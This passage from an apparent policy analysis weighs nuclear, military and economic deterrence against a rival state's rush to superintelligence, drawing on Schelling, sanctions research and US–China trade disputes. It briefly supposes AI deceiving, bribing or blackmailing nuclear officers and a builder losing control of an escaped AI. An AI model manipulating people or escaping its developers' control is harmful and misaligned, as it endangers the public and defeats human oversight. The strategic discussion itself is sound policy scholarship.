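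These limits apply to perfect prediction, which an attacker might not need. A hard problem can have approximate solutions that are good enough, and a submarine's captain can't move to a randomly chosen ocean every hour. It is unclear how accurate the attacker's predictions would have to be.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for this in the ordinary nuclear case. A first strike is worthwhile only if its prize is worth more than

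(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is a fixed cost of attacking. With a prize of 100, a fixed cost of 10 and retaliation that would cost 1,000, the attacker needs a 92 percent chance of success. If retaliation would cost 10,000, it needs 99 percent.

Suppose the rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten only 90 percent of the time, before counting any other weapons. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single survivor would probably spoil any victory. The paper that supplies the formula nevertheless predicts that fear of retaliation won't lead to restraint in an AI race, because it assumes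 that the loser can't strike back, which Fearon disputes.

Fearon admits an exception. If AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control a country's nuclear weapons, he isn't sure what anyone could do about it. He considers highly effective mind control fanciful, but deceiving or bribing a few key officers would require much less capability, so this may be the weakest part of his case.

Rendall and colleagues object more generally to Fearon's approach. He questions the value of trying to define an intelligence we can't yet conceive of, and they reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People couldn't have imagined viruses before modern medicine. Guessing whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason not to treat Fearon's conclusion as certain, but it doesn't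 show how likely he is to be wrong.

### The case that cheap engineering could defeat the second strike

In a newer assessment that does not rely on unimaginable weapons, published by AI Frontiers in June 2026, Govind Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has been out of reach mainly because it costs too much. The attacker has to prevent a launch on warning, find the submarines and mobile launchers, destroy the silos, and intercept what survives. It also has to overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. If AI did most of the design and engineering, the leading state could work on all of these problems at once by the mid-2030s.

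Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and the United States plans to launch the first of a group in 2028. Satellites with lasers might find submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could attack the missiles that survived a first strike. More accurate missiles would allow much smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to order one.

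Pimpale's argument depends on how much one side must spend to cancel out the other's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defence loses the contest, but it wins if AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000. That would be a hundredfold cut. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold cut, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile.

Even a tenfold cut in cost would require savings on production and parts as well as on research. At the two rocket companies that Pimpale examines, production accounts for 31 to 51 percent of spending, so rockets would become only two to three times cheaper if research and administration cost nothing. Pimpale gives some reason to expect further savings, since the instruments that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, while their physical parts may cost only a few thousand.

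Winter-Levy doubts that AI will make the oceans transparent soon. Seawater blocks most signals, background noise is increasing, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. Defenders can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale's plan also doesn't address a bomb that is already hidden in a warehouse. But the plan does show that Fearon can't rule out a disarming strike on the grounds that it would be too expensive.

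### What would decide the dispute

Much depends on how quickly the leader turns better AI into working weapons. If the satellites, interceptors and underwater drones take ten years to build and deploy, its rival's second-strike capability will probably last for most of the decade after superintelligence arrives. An intelligence recursion could shorten that period by speeding up design. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change the conclusions she reached with Winter-Levy. Fearon's argument is also less secure in that case, because many of his countermeasures take time.

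How quickly the other side can respond matters just as much. It could isolate networks, move launchers more often and deploy simple decoys fairly quickly, but new submarines take years. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that these responses only delay the problem, and that a nuclear state without comparable AI will eventually fall too far behind to protect its deterrent. But *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that a country with powerful AI of its own could probably preserve its ability to retaliate through constant innovation, though at the risk of an arms race. A state a few months behind the leader is therefore in a much better position than one that has given up advanced AI.

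Beliefs could matter more than actual capabilities. Karl Mueller warns in the same RAND collection as Fearon that even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack first. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it could retaliate.

The same uncertainty can restrain the leader and frighten its rival. Suppose both think that an American first strike on China would have a 70 percent chance of success. In the example above, the United States needs 92 percent, so it doesn't attack. China may still find a 70 percent chance of losing its whole arsenal intolerable. It might prepare its missiles to launch on shorter notice, or attack the American project before the odds get worse. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis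 in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. His argument is therefore better evidence that the leader would hesitate to attack than that its rival would stay calm.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the winner of the race won't rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives. If it doesn't, they argue, countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate, and everyone will be in danger whoever wins.

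### Whether to punish the attempt or wait for misuse

A state that expects its second-strike capability to survive can let its rival succeed and threaten retaliation only for what the rival does next, such as an invasion, an attack on the state's nuclear forces, or an ultimatum that endangers its government's survival. Such acts are much easier to recognise than a dangerous training run, and they give the victim a strong reason to fight back. America's economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Winter-Levy points out that this gives Washington limited influence over what Moscow cares about most. Mazarr wants states to preserve many ways of retaliating against an attack enabled by superintelligence, because guaranteed retaliation kept the nuclear peace in the Cold War.

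This threat doesn't deter smaller abuses. Fearon accepts that better conventional weapons could help a state seize territory that its nuclear-armed rival doesn't consider vital. A winner with subnuclear dominance could take an island, cripple a few companies and then demand better terms of trade, without doing anything that the loser would fight a nuclear war over. To deter these acts, the loser needs smaller punishments that the winner can't block or easily absorb.

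A state has to threaten punishment for the attempt itself if punishment would be useless once the rival has succeeded. This is true if the state has no secure second strike, or if it expects superintelligence to produce disarming weapons before the state can adapt. It is also true if the punishment would lose its force as the winner grows richer, even if the loser's missiles remain safe. The same applies if the main fear is that the builder will lose control of its AI, because retaliating against the builder wouldn't restrain the escaped AI and would weaken a country whose help might be needed.

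If punishment is tied to the attempt, a state again has to detect a dash, which is difficult, and the threat may still be hard to believe beforehand. For some weapons, a state could instead punish later steps that would let the winner disarm it, such as filling the sea with drones that follow the threatened state's submarines. These steps are easier to see than progress inside a laboratory and leave some time to respond, but they may look defensive. The United States is already working on space-based interceptors, and no rival has gone to war to stop it. A secret intrusion into command networks might give no warning, so a state has to protect those networks before its rival succeeds.

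## Linking AI development to nuclear or conventional retaliation

A state's best means of punishing a rival's AI project may have nothing to do with AI. Russia, for example, is far behind the United States in AI but has a nuclear arsenal of similar size. Its most frightening threat against an American rush to develop advanced AI would therefore be military.

Strategists call this cross-domain deterrence. *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Lindsay and Gartzke, 2016) defines it as threatening one kind of harm to discourage a different kind of act, such as threatening a military strike in response to a cyberattack.

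### Why states answer in a different field

Cross-domain deterrence is an ancient practice. Sparta tried to deter Athens with its army, while Athens tried to deter Sparta with its navy. The term is much newer, and *Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2019) traces the concept to the end of George W. Bush's presidency, when American officials faced new threats to military satellites and computer networks.

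States do this partly because a response in the same field may be weak. Russia could threaten to race the United States to superintelligence, but nobody would believe it could win. Successful deterrence also pushes rivals into new fields because, as Lindsay and Gartzke observe, a challenger blocked by a threat has reason to find a way around it. Nuclear weapons make conquering a great power extremely dangerous, so a state that wants dominance might seek it through AI instead. A rival that threatens war over a dash for superintelligence is trying to block that route too.

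Such threats are harder to interpret than threats within one domain. In 2010 the Pentagon convened a working group on the problem. According to Lindsay and Gartzke, its members worried that new weapons had no record of past use and that states shared no norms about which responses were proportionate. One side's attempt to calm a crisis could then provoke the other to strike first. If the United States put bombers on alert after detecting a suspicious Chinese training run, Beijing would have to guess whether this was a warning about AI, a bluff, or preparation for war over Taiwan.

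The threatening government may be just as unsure. Lindsay and Gartzke point out that a state can't threaten credibly if it doesn't yet understand its own options. Few governments have had reason to decide what they would do about an intelligence recursion in another country.

### Threatening war over a training run

Suppose China warns that it will attack American military bases if an American company begins an intelligence recursion. The recursion kills nobody and crosses no border, so any military response is out of proportion to the harm done so far. Hendrycks and Khoja compare the response with the future harm, and argue that threatening sabotage can be proportionate when a rival is seeking complete power. But sabotage targets the project, whereas attacking a military base would kill people who had no part in the project and leave it running.

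China would also have no visible attack to respond to. A government can show its citizens and allies the damage from an invasion, but its evidence of a recursion would be intelligence reports about software running in a foreign building. The Pentagon group asked how a state could credibly threaten military retaliation for cyberattacks that might turn out to be nuisances. Threatening to retaliate for a recursion would raise the same problem, because the recursion might stall after two weeks.

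China would also have to weigh its own losses. Suppose, on the scale where the prize of a dash is 100, that a nuclear war would be a loss of 10,000 for each country and subjugation a loss of 1,000 for China. Suppose also that Chinese leaders think the American project has a 60 percent chance of success. They think success would have a 50 percent chance of bringing a decisive advantage, and that there is a 50 percent chance the United States would then use that advantage to subjugate China. The chance of subgugation is therefore 15 percent, and China's expected loss from the project is 150. A leader who reasons this way would not start a nuclear war to stop the project, even if subjugation were certain.

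Leaders have gone to war over forecasts before. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. But Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. A leader facing a nuclear power has a strong reason to wait to see whether the forecast comes true, although the leader's own state could lose its ability to retaliate by waiting.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

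A state can still put pressure on a rival by raising the risk of a war that it would never start on purpose. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) gives the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, it might tip over by accident, so the other has a reason to row.

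A state makes what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance" when it takes steps that create a real risk of war and cannot fully control whether war follows. He compared the brink of war to a slope that gets steeper toward the bottom, where someone may slip despite his best efforts and drag down the person roped to him.

In the earlier example, a dash has a 60 percent chance of success, a prize worth 100 and a cost of 10, so the United States expects a net gain of 50. If dashing also carries a 1 percent chance of a war in which each side loses 10,000, the expected loss from war is 100, and the United States does better to abstain, as it would at any risk above 0.5 percent. China, which expects to lose 150 from the project, would accept a risk of up to 1.5 percent if that would stop it. China can therefore credibly threaten to create a 1 percent risk of war, which is enough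 to deter the United States, although a threat of certain war would not be believable.

The result depends on how much each side cares. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Risk of war needed to deter the United States | Highest risk China would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| The United States sees only an even chance that China would create the risk | 1% | 1.5% |
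| The United States values abstaining at −30 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Subjugation would cost China 200 instead of 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| The prize is worth 1,000 to the United States | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The threat fails in the last two rows because China would have to run a greater risk than the project is worth to it. If both countries believe that superintelligence will decide their futures, the values in both columns rise, and the outcome depends on which rises more.

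The risk can also accumulate over time. Schelling suggested that a 1 percent risk of disaster each week is somewhat like suffering 1 percent of the disaster's damage each week. Suppose a standoff over the American project carries a 0.1 percent risk of war each week, equivalent to a loss of about 10 a week for each country. After five weeks, the risk has cancelled the gain the United States expected from the dash. China reaches its limit after about 15 weeks. If both knew these figures, the United States would not begin. In practice, each might hope that the other would give way first, and a standoff that lasted a year would carry about a 5 percent chance of war.

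An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, applies similar reasoning to Taiwan, suggesting that even a low probability of nuclear war could deter Beijing from attacking the island. Deterrence is easier in that case than for AI development because an invasion would bring armed forces into contact, and the fighting could then spread in ways neither government intended.

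Schelling pictured Western forces in Europe as a series of trip wires, each of which might by chance set off a general war, so the danger would grow as Soviet troops advanced. *Credible Commitments* explains that this arrangement gave the United States an advantage because it could set up the trip wire and leave the next move to the Soviet Union. China can't use troops to block a training run in the same way, so it would have to create the risk itself after detecting the project, perhaps by putting nuclear forces on alert or sending warships close to American ones. The United States could go ahead with the project and leave China to decide whether to take that risk.

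An announcement can't replace such steps because, as Schelling noted, a government can't raise the risk of war just by declaring that it is readier to fight than it was yesterday. He was also wary of keeping an enemy guessing about whether a state will respond. If the state still has a choice, the enemy may guess that it will prefer not to fight when the time comes. Uncertainty deters when the state itself isn't sure that it could avoid a fight. This weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of ambiguous red lines, at least for military threats. A rival learns little from a vague warning that a recursion "might" bring war if the state issuing it can easily do nothing.

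Schelling argued that two governments could end up in a war that neither wants, even though someone normally has to order an attack, because governments decide imperfectly, especially in a crisis. They act on incomplete evidence and false alarms, commit themselves to positions they can't abandon, and reach different decisions depending on who is present.

For the same reason, he thought threatening a moderate risk of war could be better than threatening a certain response when a rival might not control its own agents. This applies well to AI, because a company could begin a recursion without the American president's knowledge. A threat of certain war would then commit China to catastrophe over something the president had not chosen, while a threat of a small risk would leave time for the president to shut the project down.

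### Strikes, blockades and nuclear threats compared

A state that links AI to military force still has to choose which force to threaten.

| Threat | Severity | Credibility | Room to back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional strike on assets unrelated to AI | Serious, and likely to kill people | Moderate, since the rival can strike back | Little after the first strike, though the state can hold back the next one |
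| Blockade or mobilisation | Grows over weeks or months | Highest, because the state can begin without firing | Most, because the state can lift the blockade or send troops home |
| Nuclear attack | Extreme | Lowest | Ample before a launch and almost none afterwards |

A conventional strike can deter more than its direct damage suggests. Schelling divided the cost of a limited reprisal into the destruction itself and the added risk of all-out war. Suppose Chinese missiles would do damage worth 20 to an American base, and the United States would still gain 30 from its dash. If the strike also carried a 0.5 percent risk of nuclear war, the total cost would rise to 70, and the dash would no longer be worthwhile. China would run the same risk and would also have to expect an American strike in return.

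However, the danger of escalation may not make up for weak conventional forces. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models how these forces affect the balance of power and the length of a conflict, and that length affects the likelihood of an accidental nuclear exchange. Schram finds that accounting for this risk may increase the conventional forces a state needs for deterrence.

A blockade leaves more of the decision to the rival, which must comply, endure it or fire first. But it works slowly, and a rival rushing to finish its AI project might succeed before the shortages hurt. The United States could try to interrupt China's seaborne trade, while China would struggle to blockade the American coast. China could instead blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. That would combine punishment with denial, since the American project might need those chips,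 but it would also bring Chinese and American forces into direct confrontation.

Mobilisation commits a state only if the forces can't easily leave. Lindsay and Gartzke compare aircraft, which are powerful but can fly away, with ground troops, which are harder to move out of danger and so signal more strongly that a state will fight. Warships can also sail away, but keeping them within range of attack risks hundreds or thousands of lives. A country that feared a foreign AI project could send such forces to a disputed area, although the rival might not connect them with AI without an explanation.

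Nuclear threats are far more severe than the example requires, but they are hard to make credible. If American leaders put the chance of a deliberate Chinese launch at one in a thousand, the threat adds an expected loss of only 10, and they go ahead. They have good reason to put the chance even lower, because China would be accepting a loss of 10,000 to avoid an expected loss of 150. A nuclear threat is therefore most useful in a smaller confrontation that could lead to nuclear war by accident, though the same risk makes that confrontation dangerous.

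### What American nuclear policy covers

The best precedent in declared policy for using nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear danger is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), from the first Trump administration. Under this policy, the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The text gives these examples:

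- Attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States, its allies or its partners.
- Attacks on American or allied nuclear forces.
- Attacks on the systems that control those forces, warn of an attack or assess one.

The list is explicitly incomplete, and the policy keeps "some ambiguity" about what would lead to a nuclear response. The passage doesn't mention cyberattacks, but a cyberattack that destroyed a power grid would clearly be an attack on infrastructure.

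Officials and critics disagreed about how much of the review was new. Robert Soofer and Greg Weaver, two of its main authors, told reporters that it did not change when a president might order a nuclear strike, according to Defense News' *Yes, a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* (2018). An analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) calls the added examples unprecedented. The 2010 review also limited nuclear use to extreme circumstances, but the two documents differ greatly in what counts as extreme. Both views have some merit, because the president's discretion stayed the same but foreign governments received a clearer warning about what might provoke a nuclear strike.

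Every example in the passage is an attack, and building AI is not one. The policy would cover China using a superintelligence to disable American missile-warning satellites, but not the months of training beforehand. It comes closer to addressing technology itself in a clause where the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but reserved the right to adjust this promise as technologies for non-nuclear strategic attack evolve and spread. A future administration could cite advanced AI as a reason to narrow the promise, but that would not be a threat to attack anyone for developing AI. The promise also never protected China or Russia, which have nuclear weapons.

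The precedent may even favour the dashing state. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 policy as a reason China might hesitate to sabotage an American project, since a sufficiently damaging cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. In a dispute over an American dash, a saboteur therefore faces a clearer threat under this policy than the United States faces under any existing policy.

The Biden administration replaced the 2018 review in late 2022 and updated the Pentagon's guidance on using nuclear weapons in 2024. The 2022 review kept nuclear weapons available against a narrow range of highly damaging non-nuclear attacks. According to the War Room article, both reviews leave room for nuclear threats and limited nuclear use to control escalation, which is largely consistent with Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance.

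In 2026 the second Trump administration began a less formal "nuclear strategy review", led by Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Colby reportedly wants to put less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces in a massive strike, and to give the president more "credible" options for using tactical nuclear weapons in a regional war. The association opposes adding these options because it expects them to increase the risk of nuclear war. Smaller nuclear options might make threats over lesser stakes somewhat more believable, but the reported plans concern regional wars with countries such as China, and an AI project would still not be an attack that the president could retaliate against.

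### Whether building superintelligence could become an act of war

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states could come to treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, because it could leave them without a working nuclear deterrent. On this view, a state that waits for the first attack may act too late. They expect norms to shift far enough that governments could easily justify interference, both to their own citizens and to other countries.

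The builder's allies might also oppose a dash, because the builder could lose control of a recursion and endanger even countries that trust its intentions. This broader opposition would make military pressure look less like one great power holding back another.

In a footnote to their essay, Wildeford and Delaney draw a comparison with nuclear weapons, whose development is itself a red line for countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as nuclear powers. States can therefore come to regard developing a weapon, and not only using it, as intolerable. But that norm concerns a recognisable weapon, and a treaty and inspections support it. AI research also produces medicines and ordinary software, and no treaty defines which research is forbidden.

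Even the norm against building nuclear weapons hasn't given states a general right to attack those that try. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, arguing that Iraq would use it to make weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. A state that attacked a foreign military base in response to an AI training run would have a weaker case than Israel had, because it would not be attacking the facility it feared.

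The leading AI powers also have reasons to resist a new norm. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. If a recursion came to be treated as an act of war, the American government would be tolerating its own companies' preparations for such an act and giving China a justification for attacking them. China has more to gain from the norm while it trails, but might lose interest if it caught up.

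Calling something an act of war wouldn't make a state fight over it. North Korea captured an American navy ship, the *Pueblo*, in 1968, and the United States negotiated for the crew's release instead of attacking. A norm of treating an act as an act of war could make retaliation easier to justify, but the threatening state would still have to accept its own losses, and its rival would still question whether it was willing to accept them.

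### Whether any government has made the threat

As of early December 2026, no nuclear-armed government appears to have publicly threatened force over another country's development of AI. The nearest thing is advice from outside government. In August, CNAS published Jacob Stokes's recommendation that American officials run a scenario exercise on blocking a Chinese AGI project, including when and how they might act.

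Press coverage made this sound more drastic. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes on how a state that had fallen behind might use cyberattacks or conventional bombs against the leading state's AI systems. Testing an option in an exercise does not amount to threatening to use it. The options Wilkins describes would also strike the AI project itself, so they are closer to denial than to retaliation against unrelated targets.

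A government could have made such a threat in private. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. A warning through that channel could explain the reason for a later mobilisation, and would let the other side hold back without appearing to give in. But the rival would have more reason to doubt a private threat, because it would be easier to abandon than a public one.

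## Linking AI development to trade and sanctions

A government that would not risk a war over a foreign AI project might still give up some trade to stop it. In the earlier example, China expected to lose 150 from an American project. It would not accept losing 10,000 in a nuclear war to prevent that, but it might accept losing 20 a year from an embargo. Economic threats are therefore easier to believe than military ones, although a rival can also endure sanctions more easily than an attack.

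### How trade penalties punish or deny

Most economic penalties deter by punishment. A tariff makes a rival's goods more expensive abroad, so its companies sell less. Financial restrictions make it harder for those companies to borrow or to pay through foreign banks, and an embargo ends trade altogether. An AI laboratory could keep training a model despite these penalties while exporters elsewhere in the country lost business.

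A trade penalty becomes denial when it withholds something the AI project needs. If the United States stops buying Chinese furniture, China loses income, but if it stops selling AI chips to China, China has less compute. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) distinguishes economic sanctions from strategic embargoes. Economic sanctions aim to make a government change a policy by reducing its country's prosperity. A strategic embargo aims to hold back a rival's military capabilities by withholding particular goods, whether or not the rival changes its policy. American chip controls are closer to a strategic embargo.

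Restricting trade in some goods can serve as both punishment and denial. Manufacturers use gallium in chips and military equipment, so a Chinese ban on selling it to the United States would hurt many companies outside AI and might also slow the supply of AI hardware.

### Brundage's graduated penalties

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes that countries agree on basic AI standards, check that everyone follows them, and penalise violations. He thinks the United States and China could find common ground on keeping humans in control of AI, protecting the most capable systems from theft, and preventing AI from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. He wants a range of penalties, each with a clearly specified trigger.

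| Penalty | Effect on the AI project | Effect on the wider economy |
|---|---|---|
| Ending access to new chips, chip-design tools or cloud computing | Denies it inputs | Limited |
| Switching off chips remotely | Removes compute it already has | Limited |
| Tariffs, limits on financial transactions, cancelled visas | Mostly indirect | Lost sales, finance and travel |
| Full trade embargo | Denies it all imported inputs | Severe |

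In extreme cases, a coalition of complying states would also threaten military action.

Ordinary export controls leave a rival with any chips it has stockpiled. Remote off-switches would solve this problem, but only for chips designed to include them, and Brundage acknowledges that the design would need great care to protect privacy and security. China would also have good reason to refuse chips that the US government could turn off.

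Brundage ties penalties to defined violations partly to distinguish them from preemptive attacks, which he thinks are more likely without standards. The same reasoning applies to trade. If the United States imposed tariffs because Chinese AI was becoming "too powerful", China could reasonably conclude that the United States wanted to hold back its economy and would never be satisfied. If the tariffs instead followed a defined violation, such as refusing an agreed inspection, China would know what to avoid and what would end the penalty. Other countries could also check whether the violation had occurred before joining in.

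The scheme cannot deter anyone until there is an agreement. Brundage also offers penalties mainly for states that have reasons to break the rules other than fear that their rivals are cheating. Better verification is needed to address that fear, because a state that believes its rival has secretly begun a dash may accept almost any tariff to keep up.

### How often sanctions succeed

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues studied 174 cases of sanctions from 1914 to 2000. They divided some cases by phase or goal, giving 204 observations, and counted 70 (34 percent) as successes. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 for how far the government imposing the sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. If the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, they counted it as a success. Sanctions could therefore count as successful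 if they contributed modestly to a goal that the government only partly achieved.

Their 1990 edition had also found a success rate of 34 percent, with 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape re-examined those 40 and accepted only five, which lowers the rate to about 4 percent. He rejected the other 35 for these reasons:

- In 18 cases, force decided the outcome. India, for example, imposed sanctions on the state of Hyderabad in 1948, but its army then conquered Hyderabad in four days.
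- In 8 cases, the target made no meaningful concessions.
- Six cases were trade disputes or otherwise did not qualify as sanctions.
- In 3 cases, the evidence could not show what had caused the outcome.

About half of the gap therefore depends on whether sanctions deserve credit when a state also uses force. Crediting them in all 18 of those cases would raise Pape's rate to 20 percent. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who worked on the original study, disputed the recount, and the argument continued in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

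Pape's count is more useful to a government that hopes to use sanctions instead of force, because he asks what sanctions achieve alone. The count by Hufbauer and colleagues is more useful to a government that would combine sanctions with sabotage or military pressure, although it can't show that the sanctions were necessary.

Pape attributes most failures of sanctions to nationalism and to governments' ability to adapt. People may accept hardship rather than give in to foreigners, while officials find substitutes for missing goods or shift the hardship onto groups with little power. This could all happen in a dispute over AI, especially if a government had told its people that the country's future depended on winning.

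### Threats that governments never have to carry out

Both counts consist almost entirely of sanctions that governments imposed. An embargo hurts both sides, so a target that would eventually give in does better to give in before the embargo starts. Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that researchers who study only imposed sanctions therefore see most of the failures and miss most of the successes.

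Drezner tested this with American threats meant to make other countries lower trade barriers, respect labour standards or protect the environment. Many of these disputes ended before the United States imposed sanctions, and they produced significantly larger concessions than the disputes in which it imposed them. In their 1990 data, Hufbauer and colleagues had only five cases that ended at the threat stage, but they rated four of them complete successes.

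Later researchers looked for threats more systematically. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) lists 1,412 cases, of which 567, or 40 percent, never went beyond a threat. In some of these, the threat failed and the government dropped it. According to *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, research with an earlier version of these data found that threats of severe costs were far more effective than threats of milder ones. The summary of *Replication Data for: Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* adds that threats have a greater advantage over imposed sanctions when uncertainty is lower.

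These findings give only limited support for using economic threats against a dash. Drezner's evidence comes from disputes over trade and regulation, and his theory predicts more resistance between long-term rivals. A country that expects further conflict worries that giving in now will weaken it in the next dispute, and the United States and China might each have this worry. Uncertainty is also high, because neither country can easily tell how far the other's AI has progressed or how much economic harm the other would accept.

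Most of the threats in these studies were also attempts at compellence. Hufbauer and colleagues cite one study that comes closer to deterrence, by Petrescu in 2007. It found that sanctions against one party to a military conflict modestly reduced the chance that it, or countries in a similar position, would enter new conflicts during the next five years. A first round of penalties might likewise discourage later AI projects even if it failed to stop the first one.

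### How an AI dispute compares with successful cases

Hufbauer and colleagues also recorded the circumstances in which sanctions tended to work. Most of those circumstances would be missing from a dispute between the United States and China over superintelligence.

| Feature | Historical record | A dispute over a dash |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 51% success for modest changes, 30% for other major policy changes | Giving up a dash is a major change |
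| Earlier relations | 46% if cordial, 19% if antagonistic | The countries are rivals |
| Target's government | 47% for democracies, 28% for autocracies | Favours pressure on the United States over pressure on China |
| Relative size | The typical sanctioning economy was about 105 times larger | The two economies are much closer in size |
| Cost to the target | 3.3% of national income in successes, 1.6% in failures | Could be high, because some goods are hard to replace |

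No attempt to force other major policy changes on an antagonistic country succeeded. Groups like this contain few cases, and many of the features occur together, so the percentages don't show how much each feature matters. In a fuller statistical analysis, the factors most consistently linked to the outcome were the difficulty of the goal, the nature of the target and its relations with the sanctioning country, and the cost to the target.

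An AI dispute would more closely resemble the past successes if the demand were smaller. China might refuse to abandon superintelligence but accept inspectors at its largest data centres, or agree to delay a particular training run. Even then, the rivalry would make success less likely, since only 13 percent of attempts to win modest changes from antagonistic countries succeeded.

### The exchange over chips and rare earths

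The United States and China each control goods that the other needs for advanced technology, and both have used this as leverage. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for wider American chip controls. The dispute then grew:

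- *April 2025.* The United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China raised its own to 125 percent. China also began to control exports of certain rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in powerful magnets.
- *May to July 2025.* Both countries cut their tariffs. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restrictions after China agreed to approve more rare earth exports. It also reversed a block on Nvidia's H20 chip.
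- *September and October 2025.* The United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. China then widened its rare earth controls dramatically, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes, and Trump threatened a further tariff of 100 percent.
- *November 2025.* After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the wider controls and the ban on the three minerals. The United States lowered tariffs and suspended its ownership rule for a year.
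- *June 2026.* China added 10 American companies to its export control list and restricted 46 from government procurement, as reported by Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*.
- *November 2026.* The two governments formalised an extension of the truce on 9 November, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*. Six days later, BIS released its rule on rented compute. China called the new restrictions a violation of the leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended its pause on the mineral ban.

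The trade truce between China and the United States is short. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) lists rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology among the goods the suspension covers, and the American tariff relief also expires on January 10.

Both countries gave up recent measures but kept their main sources of leverage. China allowed exports of the minerals again, and one of its airlines ordered 50 Boeing jets, which helped to meet a pledge from the May 2026 summit. The United States dropped most of its new tariffs and some of its technology restrictions. But China kept its April 2025 rare earth controls, and the United States kept restricting its best chips.

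China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, so it can cause a shortage on its own. The Straits Times credits China's export controls with helping to make Washington back down in 2025. The United States has a strong position in computing. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented foreign data centres and another 7 percent from smuggled chips.

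This mutual dependence restrains the country making a threat as well as its target. If the United States threatened an embargo over a Chinese intelligence recursion, it would have to expect to lose access to China's rare earths. China would likewise risk losing American chips if it tried to punish an American dash. The dependence seems to have helped contain the dispute, but the dispute remains unsettled.

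The expiry dates also make threats more credible. If China had let its suspension lapse in November, the mineral ban would have returned without a new announcement. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University calls this a "re-escalation switch". An AI agreement could work the same way, with penalties that return automatically unless inspectors confirm that each country is complying.

Disagreement inside a government makes its threats less credible. Trump lobbied for the return of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, a leading supporter of chip sales to China, within days of his administration's new restrictions. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing recognised that American agencies have "different practices". A Chinese leader could therefore doubt that a president who wants to sell chips would cut off the supply.

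Each country also loses leverage as the other finds substitutes. The United States decided in late 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, partly to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that the sales ease China's compute shortage in the short term but don't appear to have changed its drive to make its own chips. Brundage warns that separate supply chains could give both countries less reason to negotiate.

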